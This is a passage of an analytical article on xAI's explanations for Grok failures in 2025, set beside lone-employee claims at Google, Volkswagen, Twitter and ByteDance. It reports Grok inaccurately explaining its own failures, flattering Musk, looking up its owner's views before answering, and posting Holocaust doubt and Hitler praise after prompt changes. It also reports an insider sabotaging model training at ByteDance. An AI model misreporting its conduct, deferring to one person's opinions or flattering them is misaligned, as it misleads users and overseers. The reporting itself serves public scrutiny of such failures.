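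xAI published the prompts on Thursday, in a repository that it describes as covering both its chat assistant and the bot on X. This made the company more open, since users had previously had to extract the text from the chatbot. But a published prompt shows only what xAI has uploaded, and the bot may be running something else. In July 2025 Willison found that a line xAI blamed for a later incident was missing from the repository's history, and he judged the company's practice of updating the repository by hand inadequate.

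Prompts are also only one way to control a chatbot. The Decoder argued that xAI might be steering Grok by other methods, because the chatbot's answers about Musk and Trump had softened by April although the company said the prompt had not changed. When someone called for openness about those methods too, Babuschkin answered, "Good point". Berry welcomed the published prompts but wanted xAI to describe which data it filters out and which sources it gives extra weight.

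Almost immediately after xAI promised tighter review, one of its engineers accepted an outsider's edit on GitHub, where anyone can propose a change for a repository's owner to approve. According to the report carried by NZCity, someone using the name ExistentialEnso had proposed telling Grok to "always regard claims of 'white genocide' in South Africa as true", and other users had left encouraging comments. xAI reversed the edit before it could take effect on X. ExistentialEnso argued that if a random coder could get this far, a rogue employee would find it even easier.

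That argument goes slightly too far. If xAI was copying its prompts to GitHub by hand, as Willison's criticism implies, accepting an edit there would not by itself have changed the live bot. Still, an engineer approved almost exactly the instruction that the company had disowned days earlier, perhaps by mistake or as a joke. The incident made xAI's claim of a lone, unapproved edit more believable, because it suggested that the company's controls really were that loose. It also gave outsiders little reason to trust the new controls.

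### The Holocaust replies

On 15 May, Grok cast doubt on the figure of six million Jews murdered in the Holocaust. It attributed the figure to "mainstream" sources and added that "numbers can be manipulated for political narratives". Historians overwhelmingly accept the figure, which rests on Nazi German documents and on population studies from before and after the war.

On Friday Grok attributed its Holocaust answer to a "programming error, not intentional denial", which it traced to the unauthorized change of 14 May (The Express Tribune, 2025). Its explanations were again inconsistent. Futurism (2025) quotes one reply in which Grok described the answer as "nuanced, not skeptical", and another in which it claimed that xAI had attributed the error to a rogue employee, which the statement of 15 May did not do.

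NZCity presents the "programming error" as xAI's explanation, but the phrase comes from Grok's reply. The Decoder noted on 19 May that xAI had not clarified whether the Holocaust answer was related to the prompt change. It later suggested that the two might be related. The temporary prompt that Tufekci got from Grok reportedly included an instruction to be sceptical of mainstream narratives generally, and Grok could have applied that scepticism to the Holocaust.

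The dates count slightly against a shared cause, because the South Africa replies had stopped on Wednesday and Grok gave its Holocaust answer on Thursday. The two could still have the same cause if xAI removed the unauthorized text in stages, which is compatible with Grok's claim that xAI had fixed the problem "by" 15 May.

Another possible cause is the prompt that xAI published. Newsday reports that on Thursday the text on GitHub included the lines "You are extremely skeptical. You do not blindly defer to mainstream authority or media." The New York Times collected other answers from the same period that seem to result from those lines. When asked for biographical details of the actor Timothée Chalamet, Grok said it was cautious about mainstream sources on his career. In another conversation, it estimated a 60 to 70 percent chance that the 2024 attempt to assassinate Trump was at least partly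 staged. The Times thought some of these replies, including the one about Chalamet, showed Grok working as intended.

An instruction that xAI had approved therefore explains the Holocaust answer at least as well as the unauthorized change does. If the published lines caused the answer, it was an artefact of an approved prompt, and the unauthorized change was wrongly blamed. By 21 May, The Decoder found Grok relying on mainstream academic sources for questions about the Holocaust. Publishing the text of the 14 May modification would have helped separate the two explanations, because readers could have checked whether it mentioned mainstream sources.

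## July 2025 and after: Grok failures that xAI did not blame on staff

On 8 July 2025, nearly eight weeks after the South Africa replies, Grok praised Adolf Hitler on X and called itself "MechaHitler", a reference to a boss in an old video game. This time xAI blamed a software update rather than any person. It attributed another failure that month to the model's own reasoning, and in November Musk blamed users for one. These explanations are useful to compare with the two claims about staff because they concern the same product and come from the same company and owner.

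### The update of 7 July

The Hitler posts grew out of an argument about floods that had just killed children at a summer camp in Texas. A troll account named Cindy Steinberg called the dead children "future fascists". *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that Grok responded by remarking on people "with surnames like 'Steinberg'". When a user asked which twentieth-century figure was best suited to deal with the problem, it answered "Adolf Hitler, no question", and it later wrote approvingly of camps. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that some of the Nazi references were unprompted.

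In an apology posted late that Friday, xAI traced the posts to the code that prepares text for the bot on X. An update to this code at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on Monday 7 July had added "deprecated instructions" (programmers' term for instructions that are retired but not yet deleted) to what the model received. The update was live for 16 hours, until xAI switched the bot off on Tuesday afternoon. These times match what users saw.

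xAI also published the added text, which came to eleven instructions. Most were mundane, such as replying in the language of the post and leaving out links. One told Grok to be "maximally based", slang for holding opinions without caring whom they offend. Another repeated the line about not deferring to mainstream authority or media that xAI had posted on GitHub in May, so part of the retired text had been official policy less than two months earlier. Other lines had never appeared in the published prompts, as Willison found. xAI may have retired them before it began publishing, or used them without publishing them. Either way, somebody at the company had presumably written these instructions on purpose and put them into use. If xAI's account is true, the accident was that they came back.

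xAI disclosed far more in July than it had in May, when it withheld the text of the modification. It published embarrassing instructions within days, which makes its silence about the May text harder to excuse. But it was again vague about people, and did not identify who wrote and released the update or say whether they had followed the review procedure it had promised in May. A check on prompt edits might well have missed the problem anyway, because the text arrived through a code release.

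eWeek's *Elon Musk's AI Chatbot Struggles to Provide Neutral Political Answers* (2025) attributes the "MechaHitler" episode to a rogue employee, although xAI never did. The phrase had evidently become associated with the company in May.

### What the ablation tests can show

xAI ran ablations to find out which instructions had caused the problem. An ablation removes one part of a system and repeats the same test. If Grok stops praising Hitler when a particular line is removed, that line was contributing to the behaviour.

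xAI blamed three lines. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to understand the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them in its response, and the last told it to reply "just like a human" and keep the reply engaging. According to xAI, these lines led Grok to put being engaging ahead of its core values. They also made it follow the earlier posts in a thread, so that hate speech from users came back in its replies.

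This is better evidence than xAI offered in February or May. It describes a mechanism, and an outsider with the same model and the full prompt could repeat the test. However, xAI published only its conclusions, without saying how many posts it tested or how often each version of the prompt produced an offensive reply. An ablation also measures only the effect of the parts removed. xAI had approved a different line about political incorrectness a few days earlier, and if that line stayed in the prompt throughout, the tests could not show how much it contributed.

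xAI further claimed that the cause was independent of the underlying language model, and that no other service using Grok's models was affected. That fits a fault in the code of the X bot, but it doesn't clear the model. Ian Bicking, whom Willison quotes, argued that a system prompt tweak could not push other companies' models into racism and Nazism. Willison added that even if the new prompt had unlocked the behaviour, the fact that it could do so pointed to a much looser approach to safety at xAI. Bicking probably overstates how robust other models are, since people do find ways round their rules. Still, two of the three lines are instructions that almost any company might give a social media bot, and one would not expect them to end in praise for Hitler.

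Musk's account differed from the company's. On 9 July he wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and too easy to manipulate. On 12 July, in a post reproduced by Maginative, he wrote that he had spent several hours trying to fix the problem with the system prompt, but that "there is too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". He was therefore blaming pretraining for at least part of the problem, while xAI's apology, issued around the same time, absolved the model. On the day of the posts, Grok had given another explanation, attributing them to "an earlier model iteration".

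These accounts are partly compatible. The update can explain why the posts began that night, and the trained weights can explain why instructions about tone and engagement produced Nazi material rather than just rude jokes. xAI's explanation of the trigger is convincing, but its claim that the model played no part is much less so.

### The instructions that xAI approved

The retired instructions came back by accident, but xAI was also deliberately making Grok more politically incorrect. In June, Musk had accused the chatbot of "parroting legacy media" after it told a user that right-wing violence in America tended to be deadlier, a claim that several studies support. He then asked X users for "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true" statements to train it on. Czopek found that the replies included claims that Covid-19 vaccines had killed millions and that second-hand smoke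 does not exist.

On 4 July Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok significantly. Over the holiday weekend the company changed the public prompt, telling Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased and to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", as long as they were well substantiated. Users soon complained. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports a reply in which Grok called electing more Democrats "detrimental" and cited the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Lucas Hansen of CivAI, a non-profit that explains AI to the public, thought the new prompt was more aggressive than the previous one.

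Willison first guessed that these published lines had caused the Hitler posts, which was reasonable because nobody outside xAI knew about the others. The timing now somewhat favours xAI's explanation, since the approved lines went in a day or so before the code update and the Hitler posts came in the hours after it. But xAI removed the "politically incorrect" line from the bot's prompt after the incident, so someone there may have thought it had contributed, or at least that it looked bad.

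The line came back on 15 July, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*. MediaPost's *After Antisemitic Responses, xAI Says Grok's Been Updated* also describes it as part of the Grok 4 prompt after that day's update. BusinessGhana's *xAI says it has fixed Grok 4's problematic responses* says instead that the update seems to have removed the permission. The reports may conflict because xAI kept separate prompts for the bot on X and for its chat assistant, and reporters may have looked at different files.

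If xAI did restore the line, which had been approved from the start, it did so knowing what had happened the week before. No comparable wave of Hitler posts seems to have followed, which suggests that the line alone was not enough to cause the first wave. The comparison is rough because xAI had released Grok 4 in the meantime and changed other parts of the prompt.

The approved and accidental instructions were very similar. The approved one told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, and the accidental one told it that it was not afraid to offend the politically correct. Anyone who saw a rude political reply on the morning of 8 July could not have told which instruction had produced it, or so whether it was deliberate design or an artefact. The software fault was apparently real, but it pushed Grok further in a direction xAI had already chosen.

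### The New York Times analysis

In September 2025 The New York Times tried to measure how much the approved edits had changed Grok's politics. Its reporters asked Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. They used Grok's API, the interface for programmers, and supplied the system prompts that xAI had used at different dates. According to WBUR (2025), the Times examined thousands of answers, which implies that the reporters asked each question many times.

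The Decoder reports that by 11 July, xAI's updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the questions tested. The shift was clearest on government and the economy. When asked whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, Grok with its May prompt declined to answer without "neutral statistics", but with the 6 July prompt it associated the left with more violent incidents.

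Grok's political shift was uneven. Immediately after the Hitler posts, an update moved its answers sharply left, according to heise online's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk's recent "corrections"*, and xAI reversed this within days. On 8 July Grok said the number of genders was "potentially infinite". By 11 July, when a new prompt instructed it not to trust the mainstream media blindly, it called that idea "subjective fluff" and said there were two. It still leaned left on other social questions, such as abortion and discrimination, and the gap between its social and economic answers widened.

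This method resembles an ablation run by outsiders. The questions stay the same while the prompt changes, so a consistent difference in the answers very probably comes from the prompt. The reporters also tested a version sold to businesses without xAI's editorial instructions. Its answers were much more neutral, which The Decoder took as evidence that the slant on X came from deliberate editorial choices. That seems right for the questions whose answers changed, but the answers to the social questions suggest that tendencies learned in training limit what an edited prompt can do.

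The method depends on having the right prompts. Some of the retired instructions of 7 July were not in the published record, so a reconstruction from that record would miss part of what the bot was running that night. But because the analysis relies on that record, it mostly covers edits that xAI made openly, and nobody disputes that those were authorized.

One of those edits can be traced fairly directly to Musk. Grok had named misinformation and disinformation as the greatest threat to Western civilisation. Musk called this an "idiotic response" and promised to fix it by morning. Grok's next answer was low fertility rates, one of his regular themes. WBUR and eWeek recount the exchange. Musk could evidently get Grok changed overnight and was willing to announce it beforehand.

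By July xAI was approving prompt changes that brought Grok's political answers closer to its owner's opinions, as the February and May changes would have done had they worked. This supports Grok's argument that Musk had no need to act in secret in May, but it also weakens any argument that the May instruction was out of character for the company.

### Grok 4 and Musk's opinions

xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July, and within two days users noticed that it sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before giving its own. Willison asked it whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and Palestine and demanded a one-word answer. Grok searched X for Musk's posts on the subject and cited his stance in its displayed reasoning. Others saw the same thing with abortion and immigration. When someone asked about the best type of mango, Musk did not come up, according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no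 longer searching for Musk's views* (2025).

Grok's system prompt contained an instruction to find sources representing all sides, but none to consult Musk's views. eWeek reports that a July update told Grok to give extra weight to Musk's posts, but the same article gets the cause of the "MechaHitler" episode wrong, so it is weak evidence against the accounts of people who had read the prompt. Willison's explanation was that Grok had information that xAI built it and Musk owned xAI, and inferred that Musk's views were a guide to its own.

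xAI soon gave much the same explanation. A developer's comment in the prompt, reported on 13 July, described the behaviour as not "the desired policy for a truth-seeking AI" and promised a fix to the underlying model. On 15 July the company wrote that when someone asked Grok "What do you think?", the model reasoned that as an AI it had no opinion. It then searched for what xAI or Musk had said in order to align itself with the company. Until the model could be fixed, xAI added a line to the prompt telling Grok to rely on its own independent analysis.

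Outsiders could check much of this, because the searches were visible and several people reproduced them. When a user asked "Who should one support" instead of "Who do you support", Grok drew on a range of sources and set out arguments for each side. A hidden order to follow Musk on the Middle East would probably have affected both versions, whereas a model searching for a substitute for its own opinion would react to the word "you".

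The visible searches show less about how Grok was trained. xAI could have rewarded answers that agreed with Musk, and the resulting model might behave the same way. There is no public evidence that xAI did this, and the company disowned the behaviour within days, but only its training records could rule it out. Unlike the claims about staff, xAI's explanation leaves the company responsible for the flaw, which makes it a little easier to believe.

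In the same statement, xAI said that Grok 4 has no surname, so when users asked for one, it searched the web and found a viral meme about "MechaHitler". MediaPost presents this as an explanation of the antisemitic responses, but it can't have caused the original ones, because those July posts created the meme.

### The praise of Musk in November

On 20 November 2025, three days after xAI released Grok 4.1, users reported that Grok was praising Musk extravagantly. It claimed that he "edges out" the basketball player LeBron James in overall fitness, that he could beat Mike Tyson in a boxing match, and that his intelligence rivalled Leonardo da Vinci's. People then competed to find the most ridiculous subject on which Grok would still rank him first, and in one answer it said he would rise from the dead faster than Jesus.

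On 21 November Musk blamed users, writing that Grok had been "unfortunately manipulated by adversarial prompting", meaning that people had worded their questions to draw out bad answers. Many of the replies then disappeared from X.

Musk was partly right to blame adversarial prompts. Someone who asks whether he would beat a prophet at resurrection is looking for a silly answer, and the funniest examples spread furthest. But users also reported the flattery in reply to unrelated prompts, and adversarial wording doesn't explain why Grok favoured Musk in particular. A simple test would be to ask the same questions about another billionaire. If the wording alone were responsible, Grok should flatter that person about as much.

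Something in Grok probably made it unusually ready to flatter its owner, and users then exploited this. The cause might have been a line in the prompt, a side effect of training the new version, or a remnant of Grok 4's habit of looking to Musk for its opinions, which xAI had admitted in July. The public evidence does not show which, and Musk's explanation mentioned none of them. Asking Grok the same questions a week earlier or later might have shown whether the new release was responsible, but Musk's post mentioned no tests like those xAI had described in July.

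### The explanations side by side

xAI has offered fewer explanations for Grok's failures in 2026. In April, shortly before an election for governor of Kyoto, Grok reported that a newspaper's poll had Satoshi Hamada and Takatoshi Nishiwaki tied, although the newspaper had Nishiwaki ahead. An election watcher traced the mistake to an X account that supported Hamada. If so, the mistake came from material Grok retrieved and does not imply that anyone at xAI intended it.

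The table covers the episodes for which somebody gave a cause. Each episode's layer is inferred from the stated cause, which may not be the true one.

| Episode | Behaviour | Stated cause | Layer | Who was said to have intended it | What happened to the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Told to ignore sources saying that Musk or Trump spread misinformation | An employee added a line without asking anyone | System prompt | One employee | Reverted |
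| 14 May 2025 | Unprompted remarks about "white genocide" | "Unauthorized modification" | System prompt | An unnamed person, by implication an employee | Reverted |
| 15 May 2025 | Doubt about the number of Jews killed in the Holocaust | "Programming error" linked to the 14 May change, according to Grok but not confirmed by xAI | System prompt | Nobody | Fixed, according to Grok |
| Early July 2025 | Political answers moved right | Openly published edits, after Musk promised changes | System prompt | xAI | "Politically incorrect" line removed after 8 July, reportedly restored on 15 July |
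| 8 July 2025 | Praise of Hitler, "MechaHitler" | An update added retired instructions; Musk also blamed users and the foundation model | Surrounding code; trained weights in one of Musk's versions | Nobody, according to xAI | Added instructions deleted |
| July 2025 | Grok 4 searched for Musk's opinions | The model's own reasoning about who made it | Trained weights | Nobody | Kept in check by a new prompt line, with a fix to the model promised |
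| July 2025 | Grok 4 gave its surname as "MechaHitler" | A web search found a meme | Retrieved material | Nobody | Kept in check by a new prompt line |
| November 2025 | Extravagant praise of Musk | "Adversarial prompting" | None of xAI's layers; users' messages | Users | Many replies deleted; no specific change identified |
| April 2026 | False report of a tied poll in Kyoto | A partisan X account, according to an election watcher | Retrieved material | Nobody at the company | Not known |

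## Four lone-employee claims that could be tested

Nobody outside xAI has been able to question whoever made the February and May 2025 edits to Grok, or to read the company's review records. Outsiders learned more about similar claims by Google, Volkswagen, Twitter and ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, each of which blamed an embarrassing event on one or a few workers. Regulators, prosecutors, reporters or former colleagues later produced evidence that the company's first statement had not included. Only the ByteDance case concerns the training of an AI model.

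### Google Street View

In May 2007 Google began sending out camera cars to photograph streets for Street View, part of its map service, according to EPIC's *FCC Investigation of Google Street View*. The cars also recorded the Wi-Fi networks they passed, because a phone can estimate its position from the networks around it. In early May 2010 the data protection authority in Hamburg asked to audit these recordings. Google reviewed them and discovered that the cars had been collecting payload data, meaning the content people send and receive over a network, as well as the networks' names and addresses. It had therefore misinformed the public and the regulators in April.

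Google published its explanation in *WiFi data collection* on 14 May 2010: "Quite simply, it was a mistake." In 2006 an engineer on an experimental project had written code that sampled every kind of publicly broadcast Wi-Fi data. A year later Google's mobile team started collecting basic network data, and the engineer's code ended up in the cars. Google said that it had never used the data in a product, and that it would typically have captured only fragments because the cars kept moving and their equipment changed channels about five times a second.

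The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) opened an inquiry that November. It published its findings on 13 April 2012, 23 months after Google's post, in a notice so heavily redacted that the public learned little about the engineer. A fuller version came out by the end of the month. The FCC called him "Engineer Doe" and concluded that he had collected the payload data on purpose. According to the FCC's account, quoted in Webtorials (2012), he was writing software to gather network data for Google's location services and made it collect payload data too because he thought the data might be useful for other Google services. So "a mistake" was a poor description of what the engineer had done, though it might still describe how Google came to collect the data.

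That depended on what Doe's colleagues knew. He had set out his design in a document in October 2006, and TheBlaze (2012) summarises what they told the FCC about it. The managers of Street View said they had not read it. One engineer remembered receiving it but did not recall any mention of payload data. Another, who had worked closely with Doe in 2007 and checked all of the code line by line for bugs, said he had not noticed that it captured payload data. A senior manager said he had approved the document before Doe wrote it.

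These answers could all be honest, since someone looking for bugs wants to know whether the code works, and this code did. But people who had known and did not want to admit it would be expected to give the same answers. The advance approval is the oddest, because it means a manager consented to the plan without being able to know what was in it. xAI's February edit raised a similar difficulty when Babuschkin said that reviewers had let the line through. In both cases the company had some form of approval on record, and the dispute is over whether anyone paid attention when giving it.

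EPIC, an American privacy group, took a much harsher view of the fuller version. It summarized that version as showing that Google intercepted the data intentionally and for business purposes, and that many supervisors and engineers reviewed the code and the design documents. The group was campaigning on the issue at the time and seeking the government's files, so its wording deserves some caution. "Reviewed" suggests that these people understood what they were looking at, which several of them denied. But if the summary is right about who handled the documents, many people at Google had access to the information for years before Hamburg asked.

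The FCC could not get further because the engineer invoked his constitutional right not to testify. Consumer Watchdog, another campaign group, notes that the regulator accepted this as legitimate. Without an interview, the FCC found it "impossible" to determine whether anyone had used the encrypted messages that the cars picked up, according to JD Supra, a legal news site. The FCC fined Google $25,000 for having "deliberately impeded and delayed" the inquiry, including by holding back emails, but found no evidence that the interception itself had broken the law.

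Google agreed to pay but rejected many of the FCC's factual statements, according to *Google blasts FCC handling of 'Street View' probe* (2012). Its lawyers' reply, Johnston (2012), still called the collection "unwanted" and dated Google's discovery of it to May 2010. That date is defensible only if a company's knowledge is limited to what its senior managers know, because the engineer had known about the collection since 2006 and had written it down.

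The first statement correctly traced the code to one engineer in 2006, but it was misleading about his purpose and left out the document and the manager's approval. The claim that the managers did not know is still unresolved, since the evidence for it comes from the managers themselves.

### Volkswagen

In September 2015 it emerged that Volkswagen had fitted diesel cars with a defeat device, software that made them appear to meet American emissions limits during official tests. On 8 October Michael Horn, the head of Volkswagen's American business, told a subcommittee of the House of Representatives under oath, "This was a couple of software engineers who put this in for whatever ..." the Lincoln Daily News reported. He denied that it had been a corporate decision.

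Horn was more careful than that sentence suggests. In his prepared statement, *Testimony of Michael Horn* (2015), he told the subcommittee that he had volunteered to appear at the outset and that Volkswagen had not yet reviewed all aspects of the matter. CarAdvice's *Volkswagen US CEO claims emissions cheat “was not a corporate decision”* quotes him qualifying the denial with "to my understanding" and conceding that it was "very hard to believe". The committee subtitled its record of the hearing, *Volkswagen's Emissions Cheating Allegations* (2015), "Initial Questions". Horn was also not well placed to know who had decided what, because he ran a sales organisation in the United States and Volkswagen had developed the engine in Wolfsburg, Germany.

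Chris Collins, a Republican congressman, didn't accept the explanation, and his reasoning needed no inside information (The Washington Times, 2015). The software had helped Volkswagen's diesels pass tough standards quite suddenly, and senior management hadn't detected it for at least five years. He thought managers would have wanted to know how two engineers had done this. "It goes way, way higher," he said, arguing that Volkswagen was either incompetent or complicit.

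Criminal prosecutors, unlike Collins, could charge individuals and get them to talk. One was James Liang, who had worked in the diesel development department in Wolfsburg until 2008. In his plea agreement, hosted by the human rights website Derechos, he accepted a statement of facts about the origin of the software. According to that statement, Liang and others began to design a new diesel engine in about 2006. They soon realised that it could not both satisfy customers and meet the stricter American standards, so they planned software to cheat the tests.

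Horn had said that the engineers acted "for whatever reason", and Liang gave the reason in his plea. Volkswagen wanted to sell diesel cars in America but had no engine it could legally sell there, and the engineers were solving that problem. This makes it much harder to see the software as the private project of a couple of programmers, who would have gained little from it themselves, though it doesn't prove that their superiors knew.

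In January 2017, 15 months after Horn's testimony, Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty to conspiracy, obstruction of justice, and importing goods by means of false statements, according to the Justice Department's *Rule 11 Plea Agreement*. The department's announcement, *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*, describes "the company's long-running scheme" to sell about 590,000 diesel vehicles in the United States. The $4.3 billion consisted of a $2.8 billion criminal penalty and $1.5 billion in civil settlements. Volkswagen entered the plea in a Detroit court that March, and the Justice Department's *Volkswagen AG Pleads Guilty in Connection with Conspiracy* puts the length of the scheme at a decade.

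On the day of the January announcement, prosecutors disclosed charges against six Volkswagen executives and employees. The indictment described all six as heads of divisions or supervisors, according to the Oman Observer's *VW pleads guilty, pays $4.3bn in US dieselgate*. One of them, Oliver Schmidt, had visited the United States and had already appeared before a court in Miami. Attorney General Loretta Lynch said it was too early to predict how American officials might work with their German counterparts on the other cases.

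An indictment is only an accusation, and a company may plead guilty partly because a trial would cost it more. But a company with good evidence that two engineers had deceived everybody else would hardly have admitted to a conspiracy and paid $2.8 billion for it, so Horn's explanation failed. The plea did not settle how far up the company the knowledge went. Heads of divisions rank far above "a couple of software engineers", but they are not the board, so someone who reserved "corporate decision" for a vote of the board could still have defended Horn's wording.

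### The deactivation of Trump's Twitter account

On 2 November 2017 Donald Trump's Twitter account vanished for 11 minutes. Twitter first attributed this to "human error". A few hours later it announced that a customer support employee had done it on their last day, and that it was conducting a full internal review. KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, noticed that the second statement no longer mentioned an error. Headlines mixed the two versions, as in Fortune's *A Twitter Employee ‘Inadvertently Deactivated’ Trump’s Account on Last Day at Work* (2017). Trump blamed "a rogue employee", a phrase that Twitter had not used. Grok later also blamed a rogue employee at xAI, though xAI had not used that phrase.

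Less than four weeks later, on 29 November, the technology site TechCrunch published an interview with Bahtiyar Duysak, a German in his twenties who said he was the employee responsible. Fortune's *An Ex-Twitter Worker Claims He Shut Down Donald Trump’s Account* (2017) reports that he called the episode a "mistake" and said he had never thought the account would go down.

BuzzFeed News' *This Is The Man Who Deactivated The President's Twitter Account* confirmed the identification with two people familiar with the matter, since a confession to something so famous might have been a hoax. They added that Duysak worked for an outside contractor and had been on the job for about four months, so he was not strictly a Twitter employee. This had no bearing on whether he had acted alone, but it shows that a company can use the word "employee" loosely even when its account is otherwise true.

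His intentions are less clear. According to his version in The Washington Times (2017), his team sorted through users' complaints, and when somebody reported Trump's account near the end of his last shift, he began deactivating it as a "final, throwaway gesture". If this is accurate, he acted deliberately but did not expect it to work, so "human error" and the later statement are both half right. He had an obvious reason to prefer this version, since deliberately silencing a president sounds much worse. Handling complaints was also his job. He used access that Twitter had given him for that purpose, and neither of the company's statements identified a rule he had broken.

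Twitter's central claim held up anyway. A departing worker removed the president's account, and nobody has produced any sign that a manager asked him to. The claim was easy to believe from the start because Twitter had nothing to gain from removing the president for 11 minutes. xAI's claims about Grok are harder to believe because both edits favoured xAI's owner.

### ByteDance and the intern

ByteDance dismissed an intern in August 2024 for interfering with the training of AI models. By the time the story became public in October, there were rumours involving more than 8,000 graphics processors (the chips used to train models) and losses of millions of dollars. *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who ‘maliciously interfered’* (Rogelberg, 2024) included a figure of $10 million in its headline. ByteDance confirmed the dismissal but called the rumours "seriously exaggerated",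 according to NDTV's *TikTok Maker Bytedance Sues Intern For AI Breach, Seeks 9 Crore*.

In November ByteDance sued the intern, Tian Keyu, a postgraduate student at Peking University. It sought 8 million yuan in damages (about $1.1 million at the time), 20,000 yuan for expenses and a public apology (Wang and Jin, *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering, seeks US$1.1m*). ByteDance said Tian had tampered with code in June and July because he was unhappy with how his team allocated resources (TechNode, 2024). It said he had disrupted one research project in the commercialisation technology team but had not affected official projects or the rest of the business.

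The company was thus claiming serious damages in court while assuring the public that the damage was limited. These claims are consistent, since $1.1 million is a lot for an intern but very little for ByteDance. However, the company had reason to keep the legal figure high and the public one low, so neither is a neutral measurement.

*被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix), reports that the court found Tian in breach of contract and ordered him to pay 500,000 yuan (about $75,000), a sixteenth of the damages ByteDance sought. The court rejected the claim for 8 million yuan, which ByteDance had based on wrongful damage rather than on the contract, and the demand for an apology. ByteDance appealed, and the appeal was still pending as of 13 October 2026.

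The date of the court's ruling is unclear. 杨 (2026), in *字节前实习生田柯宇回应“模型投毒*, places it shortly before Tian won a best paper award at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. That seems too early, because Yicai, a financial news service, still described the lawsuit as in progress when it reported the award on 4 December 2024. Reports also differ on his wages. According to IT之家's *挑战李飞飞*, which relays a Bloomberg interview, he lost all his pay on top of the 500,000 yuan. Tian has described the 500,000 as equal to his three years of pay plus some of the company's legal costs, which suggests that the lost pay was part of that sum.

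The award compensates ByteDance for a broken contract, so it can't be read as an estimate of the damage. The reports do not explain why the wider claim failed. The judges may have thought that the harm was small, that ByteDance had not proved it, or that an intern's liability should have a limit.

Better evidence on the main question came from Tian, who by October 2026 had raised nearly $30 million for his own AI company. He told Bloomberg that he had shut down another intern's program. In a podcast on 12 October, he said the other intern had been taking resources from colleagues and stopping their programs, and that the team's leader had done nothing about complaints. Tian had ChatGPT-style software write him a program that would make the other intern's tasks stop or hang. He denied wanting more computing power for himself and called his motive a kind of simple justice. His account overlaps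 with ByteDance's, because a quarrel over who was using up the team's computers is also a quarrel about resources.

ByteDance's core claim is therefore about as secure as such a claim can be. The person it accused has publicly admitted interfering without permission, and nobody involved has suggested that a manager told him to. The scale of the interference is disputed. Soon after the podcast, former colleagues circulated a long document that disputes his version and goes well beyond what ByteDance said in 2024.

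| Account | How long it lasted | What it disrupted |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance, 2024 | June and July 2024 | One research project; no official projects |
| Tian, 2026 | About five times in about ten days | Another intern's program |
| Former colleagues, 2026 | Four months | LlamaGen, a research project with up to 100 processors, then Goku, a strategically important video project |

The colleagues' document describes the kind of records that xAI has never released. On 30 July 2024, while looking into a training fault, the team found altered code on one machine, in the part of the software that feeds data to the model. Login records showed that only Tian and the machine's owner had used it. The next day the team found more suspicious code in Tian's personal directory, some of it aimed at gradient processing, the step that works out how to adjust the weights. If the records are as they describe,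 they are hard to reconcile with five manual interruptions of one person's program.

Three people signed the document. 凤凰网 looked them up on GitHub and found that all three had interned at ByteDance and that two were joint first authors on the Goku work. This is good evidence that they were there, but weaker evidence that everything in the document is true, because they were the injured party and the site relied on their description of the logs. Neither ByteDance nor Tian had responded to the new claims when the article appeared. If the colleagues are right about Goku, the company also understated the damage in 2024, even if it was right about who caused it.

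By all three accounts, Tian disrupted model training at ByteDance by himself. His case offers little support for the idea that one insider could quietly steer a training run, because stopping a program or corrupting a calculation requires much less control than producing a chosen opinion, and nobody has accused him of trying to teach a model anything. Retraining Grok to hold a particular political opinion would probably take several teams, so a lone-employee explanation is more plausible for a system prompt than for the weights.

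The ByteDance case suggests that sabotage of training can stay hidden longer than an edit to a prompt. Users spotted both Grok edits within days. Tian's colleagues say the faults at ByteDance came and went, and that for months the team could not tell whether to blame the hardware, the data, the settings or the code. They also say Tian attended the meetings where the team tried to find the cause.

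### Access to people and records

None of the four companies' first statements contained enough to check its main claim. Each case moved forward because of somebody with direct knowledge or a record made at the time. Duysak and Tian talked, and the claims about them held up. Liang also talked, under threat of prison, and Volkswagen's claim collapsed. Google's engineer stayed silent, and the question of what his managers knew has not advanced since the FCC left it in 2012. How convincing the company sounded made little difference, and some kinds of testimony and record are worth more than others.

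These four claims are here because evidence later appeared and the press wrote about it. A claim that nobody doubted, or that nobody could investigate, would not have made the list, so we can't conclude from these four that about half of such claims are false. The two that held up worst, Google's and Volkswagen's, both concerned acts that could have benefited the company, as the Grok edits could have. The pattern is plausible, but four hand-picked cases are too few to rely on it.

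The time each case took is more directly useful. Duysak came forward in under four weeks, but the evidence on Volkswagen took 15 months, the FCC's findings on Google took 23, and Tian's public admission came two years after ByteDance confirmed his dismissal. By October 2026 xAI's claims were 20 and 17 months old. No employee has come forward to confirm or contradict them, but that is not yet much reason to believe or doubt them.

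## Three disputes over whether a person or the system was the cause

In the Google, Volkswagen, Twitter and ByteDance cases, a person had clearly done something, and most of the argument was about what they intended and who else knew. In three more recent cases, involving Apple, Amazon and a research team affiliated with Alibaba, people disagreed or were unsure about whether a person had caused the problem.

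### Apple's dictation and the word "racist"

On 25 February 2025, some iPhone users who dictated the word "racist" saw their phones briefly write "Trump" before correcting it. The New York Times reproduced the fault several times, according to its syndicated report in The Star, *Apple’s dictation system transcribes the word ‘racist’ as ‘Trump’* (2025). Apple blamed its speech recognition model, which it said might briefly show words with some "phonetic overlap", or shared sounds. It added that other words with an "r" triggered the same mistake, according to Associated Press' *Apple to fix iPhone dictation glitch* (2025).

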